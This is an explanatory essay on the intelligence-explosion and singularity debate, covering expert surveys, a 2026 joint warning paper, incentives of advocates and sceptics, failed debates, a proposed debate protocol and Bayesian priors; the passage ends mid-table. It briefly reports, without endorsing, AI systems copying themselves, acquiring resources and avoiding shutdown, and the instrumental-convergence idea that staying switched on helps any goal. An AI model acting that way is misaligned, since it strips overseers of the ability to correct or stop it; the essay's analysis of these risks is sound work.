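The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and successful forecasters. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the panel's survey from April and May 2026, which used a demanding definition of AGI: a system better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median answer was an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median date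 for that agreement was 2050, assuming it happens before 2100. If we treat the medians as one person's views, the chance of agreement by 2050 is half of 80%, or 40%, so "experts expect AGI by 2050" overstates what they think.

An earlier result from the same panel shows how easily survey answers can be misreported. The Forecasting Research Institute had reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance of a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI would write prize-worthy novels and do years of research in days or weeks. A critic writing as titotal pointed out that the survey had asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the world most resembled this scenario, not how likely the scenario was. An expert who was certain that it would not happen, but expected 23% of the panel to say the world most resembled it, should have answered 23%. The Institute changed both its report and *Introducing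 LEAP*, its announcement of the panel.

Conditional questions can separate disagreements that are combined in a single forecast date. METR (2025) worked with the Institute on a pilot survey of eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters. In one question, they asked how likely AI progress would be to become more than three times as fast if AI first matched top human researchers on various research tasks by 2027. Two people can give the same answer even if one thinks the condition is nearly certain and the other thinks it is absurd. With only 18 respondents, though, a few unusual answers could change the result.

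The choice of participants matters as much as the wording. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But the interviewers had invited 182 people, some found by searching for papers on terms such as "recursive self-improvement" and others through recommendations. This process may have underrepresented sceptics, because people who consider a topic silly rarely publish on it or spend an hour discussing it.

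In those interviews, academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading AI companies. Company researchers may know more, because they see unreleased models. But they may also have joined because they believed in rapid progress, or find it uncomfortable to doubt their employer's plans. Four participants had left such companies. Interviewing more former employees would be useful, since they know how the work is done and have less to gain from defending it, though some may still own shares.

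Readers also often confuse disagreement among experts with each expert's own uncertainty. If half the experts say 2035 and half say 2065, they disagree, but each may be quite sure. A single forecaster can also be very unsure. In January 2026, *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, put the middle 80% of his probability for artificial superintelligence between 2027 and 2195. A graph of many people's best guesses can span a much narrower range and leave out most of the uncertainty.

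### The September 2026 paper

On 28 September 2026, twenty-two researchers published a joint warning about an intelligence explosion. They included the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jack Clark of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), the company scientists signed in a personal capacity.

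In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. They think AI is on track to automate most AI research within a few years, and conclude that an explosion could follow, though this remains very uncertain. In their view, productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed to start one, but are probably getting close.

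The paper's evidence is stronger for some steps than for others. On diminishing returns, it relies on Ho and Whitfill's estimates, which are above the threshold for an explosion, though not clearly so in two of the three areas of AI they cover. The paper calls the evidence on computing power mixed and says that nobody has direct evidence on how much slow steps, such as training runs of three months or more, would hold back progress. GovAI's summary of the paper mentions that AI might overcome diminishing returns and hard-to-automate tasks, but it leaves out computing power and slow training runs as obstacles, which makes the case look stronger than it is to someone who reads only the summary.

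The paper estimates that AI progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation, if no other bottleneck appeared. The calculation uses the same growth equation as the simple model of self-improvement, with λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 and a first doubling of 4.5 months. A λ above one means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. That assumption is hard to reconcile with the paper's warning that extra researchers may duplicate one another's work. If λ is 0.6 and the ratio of λ to β stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about three years. That would still be extraordinary, but governments would have twice as long to respond.

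The paper has this weakness however famous its authors are. Their names are still some evidence that the possibility deserves attention, because Hinton and Bengio know the technology well and neither lists an AI company as an employer. But 22 people who agreed to sign a paper are not a representative sample of expert opinion. HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* notes that Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, took no part. He does not think language models can lead to human-level intelligence.

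The paper lists its authors' employers but has no separate declaration of interests. Four authors name Anthropic, OpenAI or Microsoft, and several others work for organisations concerned with AI risk, which would become more important if people took the warning seriously. The policies it proposes include compulsory reporting, outside auditors and possible limits on how quickly capabilities may grow. These would burden the AI companies, so they do not look like simple advertising. But large companies may sometimes welcome rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, and the paper warns that a government could misuse such powers to slow every developer except a favoured one.

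### Who gains from belief and who gains from doubt

Advocates have commercial interests. Kurzweil co-founded Singularity University, which once charged $15,000 for a nine-day executive course and $25,000 for a ten-week one. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* observes that his enterprises depend on the credibility of his vision. Altman, who announced the singularity in July 2026, leads a company whose value depends on what investors expect AI to do.

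Anthropic went further than most companies by giving a date. In March 2025 it told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* worked out what this would require and gave reasons for scepticism. A company can gain attention and investment from such a forecast long before anyone can check it. Anthropic deserves credit for making a forecast that can be proved wrong, and how it responds if that happens will help readers judge its later forecasts.

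AI companies may understate progress as well as exaggerate it, because they may want investors to expect dramatic progress and regulators to expect very little. The public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, for example, made AI's effect on the company's research sound smaller than the private version did.

Campaigners also have interests. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, relies on people taking the danger seriously. Its *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* concedes that readers should treat predictions from inside AI companies with caution because of the incentive to create hype, but replies that Hinton and Bengio also expect superintelligence in as little as five years. This is a fair answer to the claim that only people selling AI believe in short timelines, but it doesn't establish whether Hinton and Bengio are right.

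Sceptics can also benefit from their position. LeCun runs a company that is developing an alternative to language models, so he benefits if investors think that language models are a dead end. Critics such as Marcus have readers who expect criticism. In *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018), Seth Baum, a researcher on global catastrophic risk, argued that AI companies could delay regulation by encouraging doubt about superintelligence, as tobacco companies had done with the harm from smoking. AI companies would have a strong profit motive, the subject is uncertain, and they could easily find sincere sceptics to quote.

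Baum thought that most scepticism about superintelligence at the time was honest. His argument is about how companies might use it, so it does not show that any particular sceptic is wrong or insincere. An academic's objection to the proportionality thesis is just as good if a lobbyist later repeats it. A company would give more reason for suspicion if it told investors that superintelligence was near and told legislators that it was science fiction. At least one of those statements would be misleading, and outsiders could find this out by comparing documents, without guessing at motives.

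### The comparison with religion

Critics have long called the singularity "the Rapture of the Nerds", after the Christian belief that the faithful will rise to heaven before the end of the world. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the comparison carefully in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He found that some popular books on robotics and AI share the structure of Jewish and Christian apocalypses. Their writers are unhappy with the limits of the present world and expect a new one, where people will live in better bodies or as minds without bodies.

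The comparison with religion fits Kurzweil's promise of uploading much better than it fits Good's argument, which concerns machines designing better machines and involves no afterlife. It may explain why some people find the singularity attractive, why they hope for a date within their own lifetimes, and why some keep believing after a predicted date passes. If someone would believe in the singularity whatever the evidence, their belief is not evidence about whether it will happen.

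We can check whether a particular advocate believes in this way by asking what would change their mind and watching whether it does. Repeatedly postponing a predicted date is a bad sign, since failed prophets do the same. Moving it earlier as well as later as results come in is a better sign. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, subtitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The words "After All" suggest that the group had moved away from 2027 and then returned to it. The new date may well be wrong, but people do not usually revise a prophecy this way.

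The religious comparison cannot refute the claim, because a prediction can resemble a myth and still come true. People told stories about flying long before anyone built an aeroplane, and their wish to fly had no bearing on whether it was possible. A critic who thinks the singularity is impossible still has to find a false premise in Good's argument or an obstacle that would stop the process.

Some disbelief also has religious roots. In 1950 Turing considered the objection that thinking is a function of the immortal soul, which God has given to people but not to machines. He also described people who hoped that machines could not think because the consequences would be too dreadful. He thought this argument too weak to need refuting and suggested that consolation would be more appropriate.

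## Conducting the debate and recognising how it fails

Advocates and sceptics have argued about the singularity on blogs, in an expert panel, in a journal, in a book that printed rebuttals alongside its essays, in a forecasting experiment and in open letters. Some of these exchanges made it much clearer where the two sides disagree. Few participants changed their minds, and hardly anyone had said beforehand what would persuade them to.

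### Four attempts between 2008 and 2013

In November and December 2008, Yudkowsky and Hanson argued on *Overcoming Bias*, the blog they then shared, about how suddenly AI would take off. Yudkowsky expected a single project to build a machine that could leave everyone else far behind within weeks or hours. He compared this to the human brain, which is built much like a chimpanzee's but can get people to the moon. Hanson replied that most innovations are small and soon spread to competitors. Farming and industry had each made the economy grow far faster without putting one small group in charge of the world, and he expected the same of AI.

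The exchange narrowed the disagreement. Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected thinking machines to transform the world, but they disagreed about whether one project could pull far ahead of the rest. They also disagreed about method. Hanson trusted concepts that economists had already tested on past growth, while Yudkowsky thought a mind redesigning itself was too unlike anything in the past for those concepts to be a reliable guide. But they never agreed on what evidence would support either side. When AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go in 2017, Yudkowsky wrote that it supported his position, and Hanson replied that one success in a narrow field showed little.

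Yudkowsky and Hanson debated again in 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street, where the audience voted before and after. Yudkowsky led 45 to 40 at the start, and Hanson led 33 to 32 at the end. Twenty fewer people voted the second time, so the shift may only reflect who stayed.

Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), commissioned a 2008–09 panel of leading AI researchers, which met at Asilomar in California. The interim report recorded overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion and a "coming singularity". It suggested telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists were comfortable about them, but it gave hardly any of that explanation itself. Horvitz later co-signed the September 2026 warning about an intelligence explosion. Because the panel published so little of its reasoning, we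 cannot tell which of its reasons, if any, have failed since 2009.

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* symposium on Chalmers's argument was better in this respect because critics could challenge a particular premise, and one objection helped persuade him to rely less on evolution. But the respondents chose their own subjects and neglected the proportionality thesis. An editor could have avoided this by assigning a critic to each premise.

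*Singularity Hypotheses*, edited by Eden and three colleagues, followed its essays with short rebuttals by known critics. Modis's essay on why the singularity cannot happen, for instance, drew replies from Vinge and Kurzweil. This format ensured that readers saw an objection to every position. But the essayists had no chance to respond, so readers could not see which objections they could answer.

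### The dispute over whether to have the debate at all

In his 2016 report, Eden complained that critics were attacking the debate itself instead of the arguments in it. Some dismissed concern about AI as cultish nonsense, and an American think tank called Musk and Stephen Hawking "fear-mongering luddites". Eden found this unusual for a scientific controversy. He had organised conference sessions on the singularity in 2009 and 2010, and no participant had argued that people should ignore the risks of AI. The main conclusion of the sessions was that a proper debate had not yet taken place.

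Eden was right that calling someone a Luddite doesn't answer them. But people who thought the subject was silly had little reason to attend his sessions, so the agreement there is weak evidence. He went too far when he blamed misinformation for creating "the illusion of a bitter dispute". The AAAI panel had real doubts about an intelligence explosion, and a critic who calls a claim unsupported is taking part in the debate.

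The argument over legitimacy later gave way to a conflict between camps. *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes how a Future of Life Institute open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems exposed a conflict between people worried about AI's present effects and those worried about its future power. In 2026, Big Technology complained in *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* that only two opinions were getting through: that AI has a good chance of killing everyone, and that such warnings are just marketing.

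### An experiment in changing minds

Forecasts of catastrophe from AI differ enormously, but the forecasters have often answered different questions. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) contrasts two forecasts. Nine expert forecasters gave a 30.5% chance that AI would kill most of humanity by 2200, while a group of 89 superforecasters and other experts gave a 0.38% chance of extinction by the end of this century. The philosopher Carissa Véliz concludes that predictions vary so widely because "we are clueless". However, some of this gap must arise because the nine forecasters' question covered an extra century and required fewer deaths.

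The Forecasting Research Institute removed this problem in an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes the results. The 22 participants were 11 AI specialists concerned about the risk and 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters. For eight weeks in 2023 they read each other's arguments, discussed them and made forecasts.

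The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The researchers found little evidence that the groups misunderstood each other. The groups' short-term expectations also explained little of the gap, which came more from what they expected in the long run and how they reasoned about unprecedented events.

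The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers, due by 2030, would bring the two groups closer together. Finding such questions is harder than it sounds. Suppose an advocate gives a claim a 40% probability and a sceptic gives it 2%, and they consider a test that an AI system will either pass or fail.

| | Advocate | Sceptic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence now | 40% | 2% | 38 points |
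| Chance that the system passes | 60% | 10% | |
| Credence if it passes | 50% | 11% | 39 points |
| Credence if it fails | 25% | 1% | 24 points |

Each person's present credence has to equal the average of the credences they would hold after a pass and after a failure, weighted by how likely they think each result is. The sceptic sees a 10% chance of a pass, which would raise their credence to 11%, and a 90% chance of a failure, which would lower it to 1%, so their present credence is 2%. A pass would raise the sceptic's credence more than fivefold, but the advocate's would rise by slightly more percentage points, so the gap between them would widen slightly, while a failure would narrow it.

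One of the best cruxes the participants found was whether METR or a similar group would conclude before 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of the twenty-point gap.

The two groups were much closer on a broader question. The sceptics gave a median 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. Much of their disagreement was therefore about timing and which harm to expect. The study was small and covered catastrophe rather than a singularity, but it shows that eight weeks of careful, civil discussion may barely change anyone's mind.

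### The letters between Pinker and Alexander

The psychologist Steven Pinker and the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander had disagreed about language models since at least 2022. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* (2022) that Pinker, Marcus and others were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. In September 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate on AI. Pinker declined, calling such debates a spectator sport, and published an open letter in the magazine Quillette instead.

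In a passage that Alexander quotes in his reply, Pinker objects to treating intelligence as a quantity of power that rises from animals through people to an all-knowing machine. He argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

Another argument is about motives. IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese summary of a report by The Decoder, says Pinker argues that doomsday scenarios wrongly equate intelligence with a desire to dominate. His example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that sacrifices humanity to make more paperclips. He thinks it unrealistic to assume a machine would pursue one goal so fanatically. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents seriously, but wants to address them through careful engineering, independent oversight and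 human control. He concedes that he underestimated how capable language models would become.

Alexander answers the argument about intelligence with a comparison of sizes. A snake is longer than a person but not as tall, so "bigger" is sometimes ambiguous, yet a cruise ship is plainly bigger than a person. He thinks GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the same obvious way, and that later models will eventually pass people. He accepts that progress will level off at some point but sees no compelling reason for it to do so just below the human level. He also cites a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which one general factor explained about 80% of the variation in models' benchmark scores.

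The cruise ship example is a good answer to the claim that minds can never be ranked, and Alexander's argument doesn't depend on the omniscience that Pinker attributes to it. The general factor is weaker support than it looks, because developers usually give newer models more computing power, more data and better training at the same time. Scores on many tests would rise together even if the underlying abilities were largely unrelated.

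The comparison of sizes also doesn't address Pinker's point about experiments, the possible bottleneck that matters most for an intelligence explosion. Pinker and Alexander could have made progress by each estimating how much faster research would go if the researchers were perfect but their computers stayed the same.

The usual reply on motives is instrumental convergence, the idea that money, computing power and staying switched on help with almost any goal, so a machine could seek power without enjoying it. Readers commenting on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* complained that Pinker ignored this when he wrote about an "alpha-male lust for domination". The reply explains how an indifferent machine could be dangerous, but not how likely anyone is to build one. It also has no bearing on whether an intelligence explosion will happen, since even a harmless machine could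 set one off.

The letters contain accusations as well as arguments. Alexander called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" and joked that he had proposed a debate only because duels are illegal. He also listed occasions since 2019 when, in his view, Pinker had doubted that language models would get much better. That list is a reason to discount Pinker's next forecast about what AI cannot do, but it isn't an answer to Pinker's point about experiments.

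Pinker denied having made personal attacks, but in 2023 Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* had quoted him as saying that people worried about AI shared "a bad epistemic habit" with the rationalist and effective altruism communities. He also argued there that these people pile one dubious assumption on another, a claim that can be assessed regardless of what one thinks of rationalists. If a conclusion needs six independent assumptions and each is 80% likely, it has only a 26% chance of being true. An opponent can reply that there is more than one route to the conclusion. Three independent routes with a 26% chance each would give it about a 60% chance.

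### Recurring failures

Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* describes the claim it opposes as a science-fiction trope in which machines "rise up, take over, and decide to wipe us all out". This is the version found in films. Eden points out that nearly all careful writers on the singularity reject the idea of hostile machines and worry about indifferent ones instead. He also found critics attributing film plots to authors who had taken care to disown them. Some advocates encourage the confusion by using films as illustrations. But an objection to the *Terminator* films doesn't affect Good's argument, which would work even if the machines were all friendly.

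A speaker can also defend a weak claim and then argue as if they had defended a stronger one. In Mounk's *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, Kaplan, a sceptic and AI expert who teaches at Stanford, said he could not categorically rule out AI wiping out humanity, but thought it about as likely as aliens landing tomorrow. A moment later he called it "a made-up risk". Showing that a risk is improbable takes different evidence from showing that it is invented, and a story's popularity in films is evidence for neither.

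*Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity?* (Shapira, 2026) provides an example from the other side. Before an audience in Berkeley, Shapira defended the claim that "godlike" superintelligence is coming soon. When one challenger suggested that it might need more power than is available on Earth, Shapira replied that a human brain runs on only 20 watts. That is good evidence that human-level intelligence can run on little power, but nobody had denied this, and it leaves open how much power a godlike mind would need. The format made such slips easy to miss. Each topic had 15 minutes, and the audience could raise flags to replace a challenger, so if they got bored they could end an exchange before anyone had answered.

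Moving the threshold after a result is harder to judge, because it can be the right response. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter predicted that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. When the computer Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov in 1996, he told The New York Times that he used to think chess required thought and now realised it didn't. He had learned something about chess and admitted his earlier view was wrong. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson describes a different habit, which he compares to a sinking ship. Some people say that AI will probably never do something and then, when it does, ask others to stop being impressed. Someone who has moved the threshold several times should be less sure about the next one, just as an advocate who keeps postponing a date should be less sure about the next date.

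The fourth failure is to diagnose the opponent instead of giving reasons. In his 2016 talk *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski distinguished inside arguments, which address the claim itself, from outside arguments, which consider who believes it and how the belief affects them. One of his inside arguments was that a brain surgeon cannot become the greatest surgeon ever by repeatedly operating on the part of her own brain that is good at surgery. As an example of an outside argument, if people in robes come to the door with an ironclad proof that a spaceship is following a comet, we may reasonably suspect a cult before we find the mistake in the proof.

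An outside argument, like a speaker's record or interests, can affect how much we trust someone but cannot show which premise is false. Cegłowski also gave inside arguments, so a reader who thought his outside arguments unfair could still consider the one about the brain surgeon. An obvious reply to that argument is that software can copy itself, change the copy and test it.

The journalist Jesse Singal, in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, calls the most common diagnosis "the weirdo argument", which holds that people worried about AI belong to odd subcultures, so nobody needs to listen to them. His example is a newspaper column by the computer scientist Cal Newport, who wrote that apocalyptic talk from AI leaders reflects how rationalists always talk about AI, not evidence that others haven't seen. Newport is partly right, since habitual alarm is weak evidence,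 but that doesn't mean the AI leaders are wrong. Singal also objects that Newport contrasts them with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, whose interest in calm is at least as strong as theirs in alarm.

The suggestion that warnings are just marketing is also a diagnosis, and a weak one. Big Technology notes that warnings from employees could bring pauses and slowdowns that the companies can hardly withstand. *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an article in Prospect, goes beyond questioning motives and states that the real counter-argument to the warnings concerns their framing rather than their probabilities. Criticism of how journalists choose experts may well be fair, but a badly framed claim can still be true.

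Marcus showed how to avoid this in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In a response quoted in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, he made clear that he thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI would soon do, but found Coxon's account of the thinking inside two leading companies disconcerting and plausible.

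### Whether the disagreement is really philosophical

Perhaps these exchanges fail because the participants are arguing about the wrong thing. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that the debate is best understood as a philosophical disagreement about the history and future of technological change, not about the technology itself. They call the two camps transformationalists and sceptics. Strong transformationalists think AI will inevitably transform society, and weak ones think it probably will. Fisher and Severini think the camps disagree mainly over whether intelligence can exist without biology, how far ahead anyone can predict, and what path technology follows in the long run.

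Their thesis has some historical support. The historian Henry Adams derived a law of acceleration from the growth of coal extraction, and in 1909 predicted that progress would look like a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest. He reached a conclusion much like Kurzweil's before anyone had built an electronic computer, so his conclusion cannot have come from knowledge of AI. The adversarial collaboration also fits their thesis, since the two groups roughly agreed about the near future but disagreed about the end of the century.

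But their thesis applies better to the claim of a break in history than to the intelligence explosion. Whether self-improvement speeds up or stalls depends largely on measurable quantities, such as the growth of software efficiency, even if they have not yet been measured well. Results also change people's minds, as Pinker's concession about language models shows, and they shouldn't if the disagreement were only philosophical.

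Fisher and Severini are right that anyone who calls a transformation inevitable takes on a heavy burden of proof, as does a sceptic who calls it impossible. They also want a wider range of experts in the debate, which makes sense for questions about how societies absorb new technology. A historian can judge a comparison with the Industrial Revolution better than most programmers can, though not an estimate of algorithmic efficiency.

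### A protocol for two people who disagree

The exchange should be in writing, so that both people have time to check facts and neither can win by talking faster.

1. Each person states a claim with a date and a threshold. The other restates it until its author accepts the restatement.
2. Each names the premise of the other's argument that they think most likely to be false, and gives an inside argument against it.
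3. Before seeing the other's answer, each writes down a few results due within two years, how likely they are and how each would change their credence. They keep the questions that could bring them closer and drop the rest.
4. Any remark about motives, background or past errors goes in a separate section, and its author has to apply the same test to their own side.
5. Both get one more turn after the other's objections, and both finish by listing what they now concede.
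6. When a result arrives, they score it by the original threshold. Anyone who wants to change the threshold records the miss first and explains what they have learned.

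## Setting a probability and deciding what to do with it

Two people who debate by this protocol must write down their credences, and much of the difference between those credences may have existed before either person looked at any evidence. Sceptics often defend a low credence with the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence.

On Thorstad's reading of the maxim, a claim is extraordinary if its prior probability is low, and only strong evidence can make it credible. Advocates of the singularity therefore have to do more than show that long periods of extremely fast growth are physically possible, or give a few reasons to expect them.

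Strong evidence means a high likelihood ratio, and it can look ordinary. A lottery ticket may have a one in ten million chance of winning, yet its owner can reasonably believe published results that list it as the winner. If the lottery would wrongly print a losing ticket's number only once in a billion draws, the likelihood ratio is about a billion, and the owner can be 99% sure of having won.

The maxim follows from the arithmetic of odds, so both sides should accept it. A claim with a prior of 0.1% needs a likelihood ratio of 999 to reach 50%, whereas a claim with a prior of 20% needs only 4. But the maxim doesn't specify which prior to use. An advocate can accept it and reply that explosive growth is less surprising than Thorstad thinks, and they would then be disagreeing about the prior.

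### Choosing a reference class

A forecaster can set a prior by counting how often similar things have happened. The result depends on the reference class, the group of past cases that the forecaster counts as similar.

Suppose the reference class is new technologies. Few, if any, have kept improving at an ever-increasing percentage rate through several orders of magnitude. If someone lists 100 technologies and finds none that did, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next one a 1 in 102 chance. If they divide the same history into 1,000 technologies, the chance falls to 1 in 1,002. An advocate will object that none of the listed technologies could do research.

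The history of the world economy gives a very different estimate. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, notes that growth has sped up markedly at least twice in the last 10,000 years, with farming and with industry. Two accelerations in 100 centuries suggest about a 2% chance of another per century.

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, counted doublings of world output instead of centuries. In his preferred model, history consists of periods of steady exponential growth:

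| Mode of growth | Doubling time | Doublings of output |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | More than 9.2 so far |

If industry had lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming, a new mode would have begun in 1976 or 1996. If the next jump in growth rate resembled earlier ones, output would double about every two weeks. Depending on what we count, the same history therefore suggests either that another acceleration has a 2% chance of happening or that it is overdue.

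Hanson's model fits the data much better than a hyperbola does, partly because it has more adjustable numbers, though he had only a few transitions to learn from. His model also implied that the economy was gradually approaching a doubling time of 6.3 years, but by Roodman's figures, output took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019.

Roodman modelled the whole of history with a single equation that includes random shocks. He estimated that the growth rate rises with output to the power of 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%. His model sends output to infinity, with a median date of 2047, and gives a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁹ that this never happens. That figure leaves out the chance that the model is wrong, which is far larger.

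There is already some sign that it is wrong. If we ignore the shocks and depreciation, an economy that is 28 years from infinity under this equation should be growing at 1/(0.55 × 28), or about 6.5% a year. Actual growth from 2000 to 2019 averaged about 3.7%.

Roodman doesn't expect infinite output either. He reads the result as a hint that output may increase greatly, most plausibly because of AI, or that the economy may collapse. He also argues that theory explains accelerating growth more easily than steady growth. Everyone can use the same idea at once, so doubling the people, the machines and the ideas more than doubles output. He knows of no equally simple reason why income per person in the United States has grown so steadily, at about 1.7% a year since 1820. Sceptics who treat steady growth as the natural state of an economy are therefore assuming something that also needs explaining.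 But past acceleration depended on growing output supporting more people, who had more ideas. Richer people now have fewer children, so AI would have to replace the missing researchers for growth to accelerate again.

### A prior from years of failure

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, asked what we should expect if we knew only how much effort people had put into AI since 1956 and that they had not yet built AGI. His method treats each year as a trial that might have succeeded. If the chance of success in the first year was 1/*X*, the chance in the next year after *n* failures is 1/(*X* + *n*).

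Laplace's rule is the case where *X* is 2. It gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036, but it also implies that someone in 1956 should have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year. Davidson considers this much too high and prefers a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100.

| Chance in the first year | Chance of AGI by 2036, as of the end of 2020 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 20% |
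| 1 in 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 300 | 4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% |

If the chance of achieving AGI in the first year was 1 in 300, 64 years of failure reduce the chance for the next year only to 1 in 364. So "they have been trying for decades" is a weak argument. Someone who gives a much lower figure must have thought from the beginning that AGI would take many centuries.

The forecast rises if each trial is a fixed percentage increase in research effort or computing power, because both have grown so fast that the next few years contain many trials. After combining several versions and allowing a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, Davidson estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave 1% to 18% for 2036 and 5% to 35% for 2100.

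One reader of *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, which explains the method, objected that it makes no sense to speak of a first trial for AGI. Davidson answers that the trials are only a convenience, and that one can start instead from a spread of guesses about how much total effort AGI requires. This is reasonable, though he admits that those guesses are still subjective. A reader of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* pointed out that the same prior should apply to mind reading or to medicine that postpones death indefinitely. This is a useful check, because anyone who finds 8% by 2036 absurd for those technologies should explain why AGI is different.

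Davidson's figures are for AGI, so a prior for an intelligence explosion has to be lower. If AGI has a 20% chance of arriving by 2100 and an explosion would follow half the time, the prior is 10%.

His criticism of Laplace's rule also applies to people who say 50% because they have no idea. Garton Ash's *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?* (2026) reports that Hinton gave a 50% chance that AI will wipe out humanity, explaining that he didn't know how to work out the true figure. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* gives Hinton's estimate as 10–20%. If ignorance justified 50%, it would justify 50% each for extinction by AI, an engineered virus and an asteroid, which adds up to 150%.

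### Karnofsky on the burden of proof

Holden Karnofsky was co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, where Roodman and Davidson also worked. In 2021 he put the chance that AI could do essentially all the work needed to speed up science and technology at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. Many people find this too wild to believe, as he did at first.

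In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky suggests that this reaction usually rests on some simple way of looking at the claim that makes it seem very unlikely. We can turn that view into a prior and ask whether the evidence overcomes it. The harshest prior he considers applies to his further claim of a 15–30% chance that this is the most important century of all. If humanity lasts for 1,000 to 100,000 centuries, the prior for any one of them being the most important is between 0.1% and 0.001%.

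Karnofsky replies that this century is already unusual, since the economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history. He also supposes a 10% chance that people will launch a lasting, galaxy-wide civilisation within the next hundred centuries, which gives each of those centuries a prior of about 0.1%. Raising that to 15% still requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 180, and raising it to 30% requires about 430. He accepts that a burden of proof remains.

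However, this prior is the wrong one to use against Good's argument, because an intelligence explosion could happen this century without being the most important event in human history.

*The wild and wacky claims of Karnofsky’s Most Important Century* criticises the series for lacking rigour and making vague or shifting claims. This is fair about "most important", which Karnofsky allows to mean more than one thing, but less fair about his AI forecasts, which have dates and percentages. People could still disagree, though, about whether a given system met his description.

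Karnofsky's best argument is that somebody may live in an exceptional century, and we should distrust any rule that would make them conclude that they don't. A sceptic can answer that a low prior is not such a rule, because strong enough evidence overcomes it, as with the lottery ticket. Karnofsky allows for overwhelming evidence but rightly warns that we can't count on having it when we need it. That is a reason to act before we are convinced, but it doesn't make the claim more probable.

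### An example in odds

The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the method. Someone might start with a prior of 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, that an intelligence explosion will begin by 2045. They then assign likelihood ratios of 2, 2 and 2.5 to Anthropic's counts of AI-written code, its staff's reports of higher productivity, and METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast. If the three items are independent, the ratios multiply to 10, and the odds become 10 to 19, or about 34%.

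But all three items come from one company. The staff may largely be reporting the extra code, so someone who already knows about the code learns less from the survey. If the three items together multiply the odds by only 4, the odds become 4 to 19, or about 17%.

| Prior | Odds | Evidence worth 10 | Evidence worth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
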